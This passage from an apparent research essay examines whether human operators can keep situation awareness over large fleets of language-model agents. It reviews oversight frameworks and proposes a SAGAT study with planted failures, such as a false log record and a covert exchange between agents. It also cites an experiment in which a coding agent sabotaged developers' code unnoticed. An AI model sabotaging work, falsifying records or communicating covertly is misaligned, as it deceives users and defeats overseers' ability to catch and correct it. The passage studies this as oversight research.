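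Asking the operator for her judgement first is practical only for the few cases that reach her after other tools have narrowed the work. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested their proposals together, and some of their evidence concerns chatbots and essay writing. They acknowledge that people may dislike systems that slow them down and that measuring an operator's attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

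Gaube and colleagues change who needs situation awareness and when they need it. They treat it as one of several things a person needs to intervene, along with skill, authority and willingness. They divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, the operator on the evening shift would stop agent 371. In systemic oversight, an engineer would review a month of jobs, see that agents often interpret "all billing records" too broadly, and change the instructions. In compliance oversight, an officer would make sure the company meets its legal duties to customers.

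Gaube and colleagues concede that the real-time layer may not be feasible for systems of many interacting agents, and so come close to accepting the argument's conclusion. The slower layers can partly compensate, because an engineer with a month of data can find patterns that no operator could see in an evening. But these layers mostly prevent future harm. If an agent overwrites a bill every second, a monthly review comes too late for that night's customers. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, none of which involves hundreds of language-model agents.

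### A test for fleet operators

No published study appears to have given a SAGAT test to people supervising language-model agents. Xu and colleagues used the right method on drones, and Long and colleagues studied AI agents but relied on self-ratings. A test that combined the two could show which premises are true:

1. Researchers run real agents in a sealed copy of a company's systems. A separate recorder, which the agents cannot reach, logs what they actually do.
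2. Each operator supervises a fleet of 10, 40 or 400 agents. Half of the operators get a display with a row for each agent, and half get one built from aggregates and balances.
3. The researchers give SAGAT tests during the shift, with questions about individual agents and about the fleet. A fleet question might be which group has changed its behaviour in the last ten minutes, whether the missing bills have a common cause, or which job will go beyond its instructions first.
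4. The researchers plant a shared failure, a false record, a covert exchange and a single harmful act, each alongside something harmless that looks similar.
5. They measure how much harm the agents do before the operator stops the right ones.
6. They repeat the test with enforced limits switched on.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Scores on fleet questions hold steady from 10 to 400 agents, and people who score well stop more of the harm | One person can oversee a large fleet through aggregates |
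| Scores on fleet questions hold steady, but people miss the planted harm | The aggregates leave out what matters |
| Scores on fleet questions fall as the fleet grows, with both displays | The fleet produces more relevant elements than a person can process |
| Scores do not predict who stops the harm | The critics are right that the concept explains little |
| With limits on, people with low scores let through as little harm as people with high scores | Limits can do the work of timely understanding |

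The separate recorder is needed because an operator who believed a false log entry would otherwise get full marks. The questions also have to be equally hard to guess at every fleet size, which they may not have been for the drones.

A fleet also behaves differently each time it runs. Richard and colleagues cite a comparison of ten recent methods for coordinating agents, seven of which had effects smaller than the variation between runs. Researchers could show every operator the same recorded run, but recorded agents cannot react when an operator stops one. A sensible study would use recordings for the freeze questions and live agents for the planted harm.

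The hardest choice is how often to plant a problem. If one appears every ten minutes, operators will expect it and watch more closely than they would at work, but if only one appears per shift, each person provides very little data. Suppose half of the operators with the ordinary display catch the problem, and three-quarters of those with aggregates do. The researchers would need about 58 people with each display to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, or 116 full shifts for one fleet size and one kind of problem.

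Some methods for measuring situation awareness can clearly be used with people who supervise agents. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that sabotaged their code, and 94 percent failed to detect it. When a monitor warned them explicitly, 56 percent still accepted the malicious code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. Researchers could pause such an experiment just after the warning and ask developers what the agent had changed. The answers would help show whether the developers had misunderstood the danger or had understood it and accepted the code anyway.
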